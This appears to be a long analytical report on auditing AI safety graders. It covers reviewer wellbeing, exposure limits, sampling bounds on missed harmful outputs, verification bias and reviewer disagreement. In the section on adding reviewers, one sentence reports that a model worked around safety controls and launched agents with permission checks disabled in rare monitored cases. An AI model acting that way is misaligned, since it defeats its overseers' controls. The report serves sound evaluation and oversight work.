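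Reviewers can decline disturbing material only if they know what they are agreeing to and can afford to refuse. TaskUs discusses the nature of the work with applicants before hiring them, and OpenAI's guidance on outside red teamers calls for informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. But many red teamers and moderators are contractors, and those paid by the task lose money each time they refuse one. A company that wants reviewers to be free to decline should pay them for skipped items and not count those items against them. Refusals also change which outputs get read, so auditors have to record them.

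### Counseling and training

Many employers offer counseling, but the evidence that it helps moderators is modest. At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, moderators who used the wellbeing service had less secondary trauma than those who did not, but no less general distress. Spence's earlier survey found no significant link between using such services and mental health.

These comparisons could hide a real benefit. People who feel worse are more likely to see a counselor, so the users of a helpful service can look no healthier than everyone else. About 61% of the moderators said having the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health.

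Privacy seems to matter. Nearly a third of the moderators had at least some concern about whether the service was confidential, and they were more distressed than the rest. Steiger and colleagues cite news reports that employers had pressed counselors to reveal what moderators said. Non-disclosure agreements can cause a similar problem if people think the agreements bar them from describing their work to an outside therapist. A red team that handles secret material needs to tell its members in writing what they may discuss and with whom.

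Training is meant to teach people to handle stress before they become ill. Gauthier and colleagues found that negative thoughts about oneself and the future predicted symptoms better than anything else they measured, including three months later. They recommend teaching moderators to question such thoughts. The finding is partly circular, because thinking "I'm a failure" is close to a symptom of depression, but established therapies do target these thoughts. Moderators who coped by avoiding their problems also had more symptoms, while those in Spence and DeMarco's survey who tackled problems directly had fewer.

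Red teamers may need more specific protections. Pendse and colleagues borrow two practices from the theater. Actors "de-role" by deliberately stepping out of a part, and they discuss as a group how it felt to play it. A tester could use a separate account and persona for attacks, close both at the end of a session, and then talk with colleagues about the experience as well as the results. These measures are inexpensive and sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether they reduce harm to red teamers.

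### Blurring, grayscale and imagined barriers

Software can make an image less vivid by blurring it or removing its color. Facebook gave its moderators controls for this in 2019, and Microsoft's video moderation tool already had them. In early laboratory studies, people reacted less strongly to images that were smaller, blurred or in black and white.

Results from moderation itself are less consistent. In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan tested grayscale and blurring on moderators at Google, in a trial that Steiger and colleagues describe. The moderators worked with normal images for two weeks, and then 76 of them worked with grayscale images and 37 with blurred images for another two weeks. Grayscale improved positive mood and still let moderators identify the most extreme and violent images. Blurring lowered positive mood, and moderators found it irritating. Neither method changed negative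 mood. Because everyone saw the normal images first, some of the change could have come from time or the novelty of the tool.

A 2020 experiment with mock moderators tested several kinds of blurring, including tools that let people reveal part of an image when needed. Negative emotion was highest among those who saw unblurred images and lowest among two groups: those who saw a fixed blur and those who could clear a small area by moving the mouse over it. Savio and colleagues count this among the experiments in which such tools reduced bad feelings without making the work less efficient.

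Larger experiments have since found no benefit. Researchers at Flinders University in Australia randomly assigned 309 people to judge disturbing images that were blurred, in grayscale or unaltered. The three groups did not differ in how much their mood and anxiety worsened or in how many intrusive memories they had afterward. In a second experiment, 365 people chose the format. They picked blurring 14% of the time and grayscale 16%, and neither helped the people who chose it.

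The researchers suggest that viewers may imagine the details they cannot see. Most participants were not moderators, and each judged only 32 images, so the tools might still help over months of full-time work. But a company should not assume that they do, or relax its exposure limits because it has installed them.

Much of the same team then tested a purely mental form of protection. Guides for journalists advise people to picture bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen, and Pendse and colleagues pass this on as an idea for red teamers. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 202 people judged disturbing images, half of them with this instruction and regular reminders. The instruction made no difference to their mood, anxiety, or the number and intensity of their intrusive memories. McDonough and colleagues conclude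 that nobody should recommend the technique to moderators.

None of the image tools carries over directly to text. Software could hide a long answer behind a short warning, or reveal it one paragraph at a time so that the reviewer could stop once the label was clear. A model could also summarize the worst passages, but the reviewer would then be judging the summary and would miss any harmful detail it left out.

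### What the law requires of employers

Employers in many countries have a general duty to protect their staff, but few laws deal specifically with reviewing disturbing material. The European Union's 1989 framework directive on health and safety requires employers to assess the risks of a job and protect workers "in every aspect related to the work". Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees' health, safety and welfare as far as is reasonably practicable. These laws are broad enough to cover mental harm, but they don't set a maximum number of hours or disturbing items.

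American federal law is less suited to this kind of harm. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 concerns recognized hazards that are likely to cause "death or serious physical harm". A worker with PTSD from reading model outputs would have difficulty showing that the illness meets that standard, and might have to rely on state law or a lawsuit.

Newer laws on online platforms do not fill the gap in protection for reviewers. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, cites a passage in the EU's Digital Services Act that requires platforms to explain their moderation methods, including human review, in their terms and conditions. This helps users understand why a platform removed a post, but it does not limit what reviewers have to look at.

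Outsourcing makes responsibility less clear. A contractor that employs the reviewers has the main legal duty to protect them, but it has little control over the danger if the AI developer decides what they read, how fast they must work and which tools they use. The developer can address this in the contract by setting an exposure limit, guaranteeing pay for skipped items and funding counseling that continues after the project ends. Continued counseling matters because symptoms may not appear until after a short project is over.

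## How the limits reduce the number of outputs an audit can read

Exposure limits, a shortage of experts and criminal law all reduce the number of outputs reviewers can read in an audit. The fewer they read, the higher the elusion rate can be without their noticing.

### The capacity of a review team

The number of outputs that a team can read is

*n* = *R* × *H* × *v* × *D* / *k*

Here *R* is the number of reviewers, *H* the hours each reviewer may read per day, *v* the number of outputs each reads per hour, *D* the number of working days, and *k* the number of people who independently read each output. If the outputs are a random sample of what the grader passed and the reviewers find no misses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the elusion rate.

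The table applies the formula to two invented teams. The experts check answers about biology and chemistry, and the general reviewers check ordinary text.

| | Expert team | General team |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers (*R*) | 4 | 20 |
| Hours a day (*H*) | 2 | 4 |
| Outputs an hour (*v*) | 6 | 60 |
| Working days (*D*) | 10 | 10 |
| Readings per output (*k*) | 2 | 2 |
| **Outputs covered (*n*)** | **240** | **24,000** |
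| Upper limit on the elusion rate if they find no misses | 1.2% | 0.0125% |
| Possible misses per million passed outputs | 12,400 | 125 |

The general team covers a hundred times as many outputs as the expert team because it has five times as many people, and they read for twice as long and ten times as fast. The expert team would need 125 working days to cover the 3,000 outputs required to bring its upper limit down to 0.1%.

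These are best cases, because they assume that reviewers recognize every harmful output they read and that the sample contains none. If the experts found one harmful output among their 240, the upper limit would rise to about 2%.

### Replacing the assumptions with documented figures

**Hours.** Published limits on working with harmful material range from three to five hours a day. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey of research on answering hate speech, recommends no more than three hours of annotation. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, reports a four-hour limit for its annotators. Fortune (2018) reported that YouTube set the same limit for its part-time moderators. Google tells the companies that supply its moderators to keep sensitive work to five hours a day and make any overtime voluntary.

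Raising the general team's hours from three to five a day would reduce its upper limit from 0.017% to 0.01%. But these rules apply to disturbing material, and nearly everything in a random sample of passed outputs is harmless. Reviewers could probably spend seven hours a day on such a sample, which would let the team read 42,000 outputs and reduce the upper limit to 0.007%.

At the assumed rate of 60 outputs an hour, a general reviewer has one minute for each, which is enough only for short text. Ofcom points out that recordings take longer. A reviewer who listens to three-minute clips in full can finish at most 20 an hour.

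Six answers an hour may be too fast for experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave experts 15 to 30 minutes to answer each biology question and let them use any resources except AI models and colleagues. Judging an answer can be quicker than writing one, but an expert who has to look up a protocol may need just as long. At two to four answers an hour, the expert team would review only 80 to 160 outputs, which would put the upper limit between 1.9% and 3.7%.

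**Readings.** Expert studies often use more than two readers per item. In *FUSE*, all three experts read all 100 items. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested whether an AI model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security scored each plan, and one or two more people scored it if the first four scores were too far apart. With four readings per output and three answers an hour, the expert team would cover 60 outputs, and the elusion rate could be nearly 5% even if the team found no misses.

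The study by Gupta and colleagues was one of the largest of its kind. Its published group sizes imply that 67 experts scored about 700 plans. If those plans had been a random sample of passed outputs and the experts had found no misses, the upper limit on the share of misses among all passed outputs would have been about 0.4%. The same experts could have covered more outputs in an audit, because a full attack plan takes longer to judge than most chatbot answers. Gupta and colleagues still describe the reliance on experts as a significant constraint on cost and scale.

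Published human checks of ordinary text are also small, but exposure limits are probably not the reason. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 outputs. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people read 1,050 of 42,000 prompts and responses. The general team could finish the larger of these checks in a day and a quarter, even reading every output twice. Researchers may lack the money for a bigger check, or people who know the right languages.

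### When a cap on harmful items matters

An employer may also cap the number of harmful items each reviewer reads per day. If the cap is *E* and a share *p* of the sample is harmful, the reviewers must fit *n* × *p* × *k* harmful readings into a total allowance of *R* × *D* × *E*. The sample therefore cannot be larger than

*R* × *D* × *E* / (*p* × *k*)

The table shows how a cap of 50 harmful items a day affects the general team. The last column gives whichever is smaller, the number the cap allows or the 24,000 outputs the team has time to read.

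| Harmful share of the sample | Harmful items per reviewer in a full day | Outputs the cap allows | Outputs the team can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.24 | 5,000,000 | 24,000 |
| 5.55% | 13 | 90,000 | 24,000 |
| 30% | 72 | 16,700 | 16,700 |
| 77% | 185 | 6,500 | 6,500 |

The cap reduces the number of outputs reviewers can read only when *p* exceeds *E* / (*H* × *v*), which is 50/240, or about 21%. Below that share, reviewers run out of time before they reach the cap. The threshold does not depend on the number of reviewers, days or readings.

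In a random audit of passed outputs, the harmful share is usually far below 21%. At 0.1%, a reviewer would see a harmful output about once every four days. The share can be low even when many prompts are malicious, because models often refuse them. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Google's Gemma had the highest average rate of harmful responses of any model family, at 5.55%.

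Red-team sets and samples enriched with suspect items can easily exceed the threshold. In the invented batch used earlier to explain elusion rates, 40% of flagged outputs were harmful. *FUSE* tested 12 commercial models on technical questions with possible harmful uses, and the models complied with between 77% and 100% of the questions. Not every compliant answer is dangerous, but the harmful share of such a set could be very high.

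The expert team would never reach the cap, because each member reads only 12 answers a day. A chemistry answer is also less likely to distress its reader than a story about abuse. The cap therefore matters most for general reviewers who read outputs about violence, sexual abuse and self-harm.

Some research teams cap the total number of items instead. *STEMTOX* (2025), a study of toxic memes, gave its annotators 50 samples a day. *HarmPot* (2024), which rated whether social media posts could lead to harm offline, limited its annotators to 200 texts a week. A cap on all items makes sense when the material was chosen because it may be harmful. In a random audit, a cap of 50 items of any kind would cut the general team's coverage from 24,000 outputs to 5,000 and raise its upper limit to 0.06%, even though most of the outputs left unread would be harmless.

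### Where expertise and the law set the limit

The experts' time limits how many outputs an audit can read, even if every biology and chemistry answer turns out to be harmless. In an audit of real use, general reviewers can save some of that time by sending the experts only the outputs that need them. If 1% of passed outputs concern biology or chemistry, the general team's 24,000 outputs would include about 240 for the experts, which is as many as the expert team can read in ten days.

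If the experts found nothing harmful, the auditor could report an upper limit of 0.0125% for dangerous biology and chemistry answers as a share of all passed outputs. As a share of passed biology and chemistry answers, the upper limit would be 1.2%, which is a better guide to how the grader performs on these subjects. Both figures depend on the general reviewers recognizing every output that needs an expert.

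The law on child sexual abuse material can make it risky to continue reading a sample, because US law offers a defense to a possession charge only for someone who has fewer than three illegal images. It hardly affects the time needed to read the sample, since few outputs are illegal. If one in every thousand passed images is illegal, a company that opens about 800 of them has a 5% chance of finding three or more. If it found none, the upper limit on the elusion rate would still be 0.37%. If only one image in 100,000 is illegal, the company could open about 80,000 with the same risk.

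The company does not know which case it is in until someone looks at the outputs. An audit becomes legally dangerous sooner when the grader is worse at catching illegal images.

The table compares the three limits across the settings in which people review outputs.

| Limit | Audit of real use | Pre-release test set | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on harmful items | Hardly matters for passed outputs | Matters if more than about a fifth of the outputs are harmful | Often the main limit for general reviewers |
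| Expert time | Limits review of every output that needs an expert | Limits review of every biology and chemistry answer | Limits both writing the attacks and judging the answers |
| Law on child sexual abuse material | Affects the few illegal images, which may end the audit | Developers can avoid it by leaving the subject out | Prevents direct tests for illegal images without an exemption |

### Adding reviewers

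Doubling the number of reviewers halves the upper limit. To reach 0.1% in ten days, the expert team would need 50 people instead of four.

Gupta and colleagues recruited 12 technical experts in biology and 12 in chemistry. Most of the ways to qualify required either a finished or nearly finished doctorate in a relevant field or specific expertise in biological or chemical weapons. In their survey of earlier work, they list a 2025 Amazon evaluation that used three experts for 120 prompts.

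OpenAI brought in 50 experts to test GPT-4, but they covered many subjects, and each spent only 10 to 40 hours on the work over six months. According to Ofcom, they apparently earned about $100 an hour. Reading 3,000 answers twice, at six an hour, would take 1,000 hours and cost about $100,000 at $100 an hour. A large developer can afford that, so finding enough suitable people is likely to be harder than paying them.

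Recruiting in a hurry can also make the labels less reliable. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the way a developer finds its experts may introduce selection bias. For example, if it asks its existing advisers to suggest colleagues, the new experts may have the same training and overlook the same dangers.

General reviewers are easier to find, and the same calculation gives a better result for them. Ten more would lower the general team's upper limit from 0.0125% to about 0.008%. But some failures are too rare even for a team of that size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety controls, or started other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Those are unwanted actions, not harmful text, but they show how rare a serious failure can be. A random sample would need about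 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that occurs in 0.01% of outputs.

### Taking longer

The expert team could instead keep its four members and work for 125 days, or 25 weeks. Ofcom learned that Google's AI red-team exercises typically last between six weeks and three months, so this would be about twice the upper end of that range.

Developers can release several models in that time. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. An expert audit that began on April 7 would have finished four weeks after the September card was published.

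A late result can still be useful. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5, so misses found in Fable 5's outputs could reveal weaknesses in the current grader. But the elusion rate also depends on how often the model produces harmful answers, which can change even if the grader stays the same. An auditor who combines samples from several releases gets an average, which could hide one bad release.

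Long audits may also tire the reviewers. Ofcom reports one interviewee's estimate that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. Each expert would reach 20 hours at the end of the team's ten days, but 125 days would mean 250 hours. The general reviewers would reach 20 hours after five days. Ofcom does not say whether rest restores a reviewer's judgment.

Longer days carry a similar risk. The content workers surveyed for *AURA* slept worse the more hours a week they were exposed to harmful content (a correlation of 0.36) and the more hours a day they worked without a break (0.43). People who sleep badly may also experience the work differently, so the hours may not have caused the poor sleep. Red teamers in the survey were exposed for a median of 15 hours a week, or about three hours per working day, so there is some room to raise the expert team's two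 hours, but not to double them.

### Reading each output once

If each output were read once instead of twice, the expert team would cover 480 outputs and the general team 48,000. Both upper limits would halve without any additional readings.

For finding misses, reading more outputs once works better than reading fewer twice, although a second reader may catch a harmful output that the first overlooks. Suppose each expert recognizes 70% of harmful answers, and two experts' mistakes are independent. Reading 480 answers once is then equivalent to checking 336 perfectly (480 × 0.7), which gives an upper limit of 0.9%. Two readers together would recognize 91% but cover only 240 answers, which is equivalent to checking 218 perfectly and gives an upper limit of 1.4%.

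However, an auditor who uses only single readings cannot learn that the figure is 70%. If it were 30%, the true upper limit would be about 2%, but the audit report would give 0.6%. The estimate would also include any false alarms from the single reader.

Readers disagree often enough that it can change an audit's result when misses are rare. The two people who read the 1,050 pairs in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* disagreed on 78 of them, and one was stricter than the other. Agreement can be lower on difficult material. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 between people who judged whether prompts chosen for their difficulty were safe or harmful. The experts in *FUSE* agreed more, with a kappa of 0.68 on their verdicts about harm.

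A compromise is to read every output once and a random tenth of them twice. The expert team would then cover about 436 outputs, with an upper limit of 0.7%. *IndicSafe* similarly used a second reading for only a subset of outputs and a senior reviewer to settle the final labels. An auditor should also get a second opinion on any output that the first reader calls harmful, which adds little work when such outputs are rare.

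In a random audit, though, the tenth that gets a second reading would be only about 44 expert answers, and probably none of them would be harmful. The auditor would learn how often experts agree that a harmless answer is harmless, but not how often they recognize a harmful one. To measure that, the auditor has to mix in known harmful answers, which take up some of the experts' time.

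## How the limits bias which outputs are read and how they are labeled

Auditors can enlarge their sample by adding reviewers, allowing more time or having each output read only once, but the sample will still lack withheld outputs, which no reviewer may or will read. These outputs are unlikely to be typical, because the law and reviewers' own limits tend to exclude the most harmful material from review.

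### How much withheld outputs can hide

Suppose a grader passes 1,000,000 outputs, and reviewers are not allowed to read 20,000 of them. They read a random 3,000 of the other 980,000 and find no misses. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% for the elusion rate among the readable outputs, or about 980 misses. This limit doesn't apply to the 20,000 withheld outputs, because none of them were sampled. The table shows how the upper limits change with the share of withheld outputs that are harmful. The last column assumes that the grader also caught 2,000 harmful outputs.

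| Harmful share of withheld outputs | Misses, at most | Elusion rate, at most | Miss rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 5% | 1,980 | 0.2% | 50% |
| All | 20,980 | 2.1% | 91% |

An auditor who ignored the withheld outputs would report an upper limit of 0.1%, when the true figure could be as high as 2.1%. If reviewers read ten times as many outputs (30,000) and found no misses, the readable outputs would include at most 98 misses, but the worst case would only fall from 2.1% to 2.0%.

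*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical imprecision shrinks as a sample grows, but an identification problem remains at any sample size. Missing data is the paper's basic example of an identification problem, since a larger sample also contains more missing items.

The 5% case implies that about half of all misses were withheld, compared with 1.9% of harmless outputs, so a miss was about 26 times as likely to be withheld. A ratio that large is quite possible, because a rule that quarantines apparent child sexual abuse material is meant to remove harmful outputs and leave harmless ones alone.

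### A correction from medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a screening test. The definitive check may be a biopsy, which doctors seldom order after a normal screening result. Calculating the test's accuracy only from patients who had the definitive check produces an error called verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

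In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that scales each group back up to its full size. In the terms of a harm audit, the share of harmful outputs that the grader caught is

*n*₁*p*₁ / (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₀*p*₀)

Here *n*₁ is the number of flagged outputs, and *p*₁ is the harmful share of those that reviewers checked. The same figures for passed outputs are *n*₀ and *p*₀. In the cancer example, two-thirds of the 100 abnormal scans gives about 67 cancers, and one-eighth of the 400 normal scans gives 50. The scan therefore caught 57% of the cancers, and its miss rate was 43% instead of 9%.

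The correction assumes that the choice of whom to check depends only on recorded facts, such as the test result or the patient's age, a condition statisticians call "missing at random". A random sample of passed outputs meets this condition if reviewers can read everything in it. The elusion rate then needs no correction, because rates of this kind are unbiased when checking depends only on the test result, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains.

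Withholding breaks the assumption because it often depends on the content. If a company quarantines an image because it appears to show abuse, the image is more likely to be harmful, but nobody can check it. The formula would treat it like an average passed image. Recording the topic or the user's country would help only if, among outputs with the same recorded facts, the withheld ones were as likely to be harmful as the rest.

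A real example shows how much depends on this assumption. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, reanalyzed data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom had the definitive test for coronary artery disease.

| Method | Share of disease the scan caught | Diseased share of patients with a normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97.5% | 11% |
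| Begg and Greenes | 81.9% | 11% |
| Model that lets checking depend on the disease itself | 71.2% | 30% |

The last column is the medical counterpart of the elusion rate, and it nearly triples when the assumption changes. The estimates are imprecise because only 44 patients with normal scans had the definitive test. The data also cannot show which model is right. Any adjustment for this kind of missing data rests on "ultimately uncheckable assumptions", according to *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003).

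The correction is also unstable when reviewers find few misses, as they usually do in a harm audit. Cronin and Vickers varied the number of cancers found among the 40 normal scans in their example. The corrected share of cancers caught was 77% with two, 87% with one, and 100% with none. They also reexamined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% after correction. One missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

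### Worst-case bounds

An auditor can avoid these assumptions by calculating the lowest and highest elusion rates that the evidence allows. Let *w* be the withheld share of passed outputs and *r* the elusion rate among the readable ones. The harmful share of withheld outputs can be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall elusion rate lies between

(1 − *w*)*r* and (1 − *w*)*r* + *w*

The two limits differ by *w*, the withheld share. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives an equivalent result and shows that nobody can narrow the range without extra information or assumptions. Since *r* comes from a sample, the auditor must also allow for sampling error, as *Ignorance and uncertainty regions as inferential tools in a sensitivity analysis* recommends. The example does this by using the upper limit on *r* to calculate the 2.1%.

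The usual objection is that the bounds are too wide. Three statisticians proposed a similar worst-case approach to surveys in 1954, and one of them, William Cochran, later played it down because the resulting errors were too large for it to be useful. If 30% of outputs are withheld, the auditor can say only that the elusion rate is between almost zero and just over 30%.

Such a result still shows that the audit did not measure the grader's performance on nearly a third of its work. Manski argues that researchers should start from the bounds and then add assumptions they can defend. He considers the assumption that data are "missing at random" seldom credible when researchers only observe the data, as in an audit of real use.

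One intermediate option is a method by Zhou, described by Arifin and Yusof, in which the researcher states a range for how much more likely diseased patients are to be checked than healthy ones, and calculates the test's accuracy at both ends. An auditor could do the same with the ratio for withheld outputs, which was about 26 in the 5% case. Readers who disagreed with that ratio could then substitute their own.

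### How outputs drop out of the sample

**Quarantine and destruction.** If a reviewer labels an illegal image before the company locks it away or destroys it, the auditor can still count it as a miss. If the auditor instead deletes the item from the records, one miss in 3,000 outputs becomes none in 2,999, and the upper limit on the miss rate falls from 0.16% to 0.1%.

Software may also quarantine material before any reviewer sees it, for example when a user's upload matches a known illegal image. If it quarantines the whole conversation, reviewers don't see the chatbot's replies either.

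**Refusals.** Reviewers who are allowed to decline disturbing material will sometimes skip an output after reading its first few lines. Replacing the skipped output with another random one keeps the sample at 3,000 but removes an item that a reviewer has already found alarming. Suppose reviewers skip ten outputs and find no misses in the other 2,990. If all ten were harmful, the upper limit on the elusion rate would be about 0.57%, nearly six times the limit calculated without them. Passing skipped items to a willing colleague usually solves the problem.

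More errors can go unseen when reviewers decline a whole category of material. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions, each about one response and one category of harm. The grader missed 76 of the 146 harmful cases, and 34 of those misses, nearly half, concerned sexual content. The comparison would not have found those 34 if every reviewer had declined sexual material.

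A company may stop an audit after finding two illegal images, because the legal defense for possession covers only fewer than three. Dividing the misses by the outputs read then overstates the elusion rate on average, because the audit always ends on a miss. If the second image is the 800th output, the simple estimate is 2/800, or 0.25%. An unbiased estimate subtracts one from each number, giving 1/799, or about 0.13%.

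The error goes the other way if the company abandons unfinished audits and publishes only completed ones. Suppose one passed image in 1,000 is illegal and each audit is meant to cover 3,000 images. About 20% of audits would find fewer than two illegal images and so be completed. These audits would find an average of 0.75 illegal images instead of three, so the published rates would average 0.025%, a quarter of the true rate.

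Reading order can also bias which outputs are read. If reviewers leave the worst topics until last and run out of time, outputs on those topics go unread. Reading in random order avoids this bias because stopping early still leaves a random sample, though a smaller one.

Redacting names, attachments or graphic passages protects users and reviewers, but it can remove the part that makes an output harmful, and the auditor's records would still list the output as read. Blurring images can cause the same problem.

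*HateBuffer* (2025) tested a tool for moderators that paraphrases offensive expressions and disguises whom they target. Moderators took longer to review the altered text, and their measured fatigue did not change. An auditor using such a tool would therefore review fewer outputs per hour, and the labels would describe the altered versions. An output should count as withheld if the reviewer did not see something that could affect its label.

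**Privacy.** People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and sometimes crimes, and may not expect an employee to read these conversations. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which presents a method for detecting psychological risks in conversations, acknowledges that manual review of real traffic may be "undesirable or infeasible" for this reason. Its detectors examine only the AI's responses. This exposes less about the user, but can miss replies that are harmful only in light of the question.

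Anonymizing conversations is difficult because an unusual combination of details can identify someone even without a name. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) therefore recommends restricting access and keeping less data rather than relying on redaction alone. One of its datasets excludes every conversation marked as containing personal information. That rule is sensible for studying how people phrase requests, but in a harm audit it would probably remove many conversations about suicide, abuse or stalking, because people describe their own lives in them.

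Some business customers have contracts that require zero data retention. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (2025), a comparison of Salesforce and Microsoft products, defines this as leaving no trace of user data after an interaction. A grader can still check each output as the model produces it, but no reviewer can read the output later, so an audit omits these customers entirely. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, because a bank's staff may ask for harmful material less often than the public does, while a companion app may generate far more of it. Customers could have their own staff read a sample and return only the labels.

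### Reviewers who miss what they read

The worst-case bounds assume that reviewers recognize every miss they read. If they recognize only a share *s*, the sample is in effect smaller, and the upper limit after finding no misses becomes

3 / (*n* × *s*)

With 3,000 outputs and *s* = 0.8, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The adjustment applies only to readable outputs, not to withheld ones.

Triage adds a second source of error. Suppose non-experts read the 3,000 outputs first and pass on 70% of the hazardous biology answers, and experts recognize 90% of those they receive. Together they catch 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, which puts the upper limit for such answers at 0.16% of all readable outputs. Even perfect experts could lower that limit only to 0.14%, because they never see the 30% of hazardous answers that non-experts don't pass on.

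Even 70% may be too high for the answers that matter in an audit. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, 63 of the grader's 76 misses had an educational or explanatory framing, according to two AI models that classified the errors. A calm, textbook-like answer may mislead a non-expert as easily as it misled the grader. An auditor who bases *s* on lurid examples will therefore overestimate it.

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. About 1% of the cases radiologists saw in that period had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

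The second session was also a laboratory exercise with no real patients, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But the difference suggests that auditors should not measure *s* on a test set full of harmful outputs. In an audit of 3,000 outputs, an *s* of 88% from such a test would give an upper limit of 0.11%. If reviewers caught only 70% of harmful outputs in real work, the limit should be 0.14%.

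Planting known harmful outputs throughout the sample gives a more realistic estimate of *s* and may also keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one out of ten displays. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added known ones and gave feedback afterwards, but the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. So planted weapon recipes might not help reviewers notice a subtle encouragement to self-harm.

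Having a second person read each output may work as well as planting test cases among the outputs. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that people did not catch more targets with planted test cases than when two people checked each scan.

**Fatigue.** The best evidence from real work shows no increase in misses as people tire. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson et al., 2024) followed 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. Over 200 consecutive cases, the experts worked faster, but the share of cancers they caught did not change. The share of women they sent for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% by the 200th case, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

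These experts chose their own pace and breaks, which a reviewer with a quota cannot do. An earlier Norwegian study found a decline of about 5% in cancers detected over the first 100 cases. The growing reluctance to flag cases could also matter more in a harm audit, where an unflagged borderline output may be a harmful one that the reviewer missed.

The evidence on text is less reassuring, but there is much less of it. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined three people who labeled the sentiment of texts in seven batches. In later batches, two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, and agreement fell most steeply in those batches. An auditor of passed outputs could not use such runs as a warning sign, because the correct label for nearly every output is "harmless", so long runs are normal.

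**Desensitization.** Months of reading violent material might numb reviewers, making them less likely to label it harmful, or might make them more sensitive to it. *HateBuffer* describes both reactions but measures neither, so an auditor cannot assume that experienced reviewers have become too lenient. Giving reviewers some of the same outputs again months later would show whether their standards had shifted.

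The order of questions on a labeling form can change the labels, so two audits are comparable only if they use the same form. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% when asked about offensive language first.

Existing labels can be unreliable too. When Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel prompts from a widely used safety dataset, the new labels matched the old ones for 72.5% of prompts. Annotators changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. They changed 18.7% of prompts that disguised their purpose from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the rest. An auditor who estimates *s* with planted items from such a dataset should have people check the labels first.

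### Psychiatrists who disagreed about safety

The formula with *s* assumes that each output has a correct label that a careful reviewer could find. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption at Stanford. Three certified psychiatrists held a 90-minute session to align their standards, then rated 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the severity and likelihood of harm.

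Their agreement was poor on every quality. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.85 for the harm scores of *FUSE*'s chemical and biological safety experts. Disagreement was especially high on the most dangerous topics. Scores differed from the average by 0.60 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Disagreement was about as high for responses that might reinforce hallucinations as for those about suicide.

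Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle. The first prioritized whether a response could hurt someone, the second whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. The third also wanted the AI to say explicitly that it was not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for respecting its limits. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 for this, the third nearly always gave a 2.

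The study is small, and parts of it are hard to interpret. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats high scores on the two harm scales as meaning more harm. The third psychiatrist's averages on those scales were above 4.7, so it is unclear whether this person saw the most danger or the least. An intraclass correlation can also be low because nearly all the scores fall at one end of the scale.

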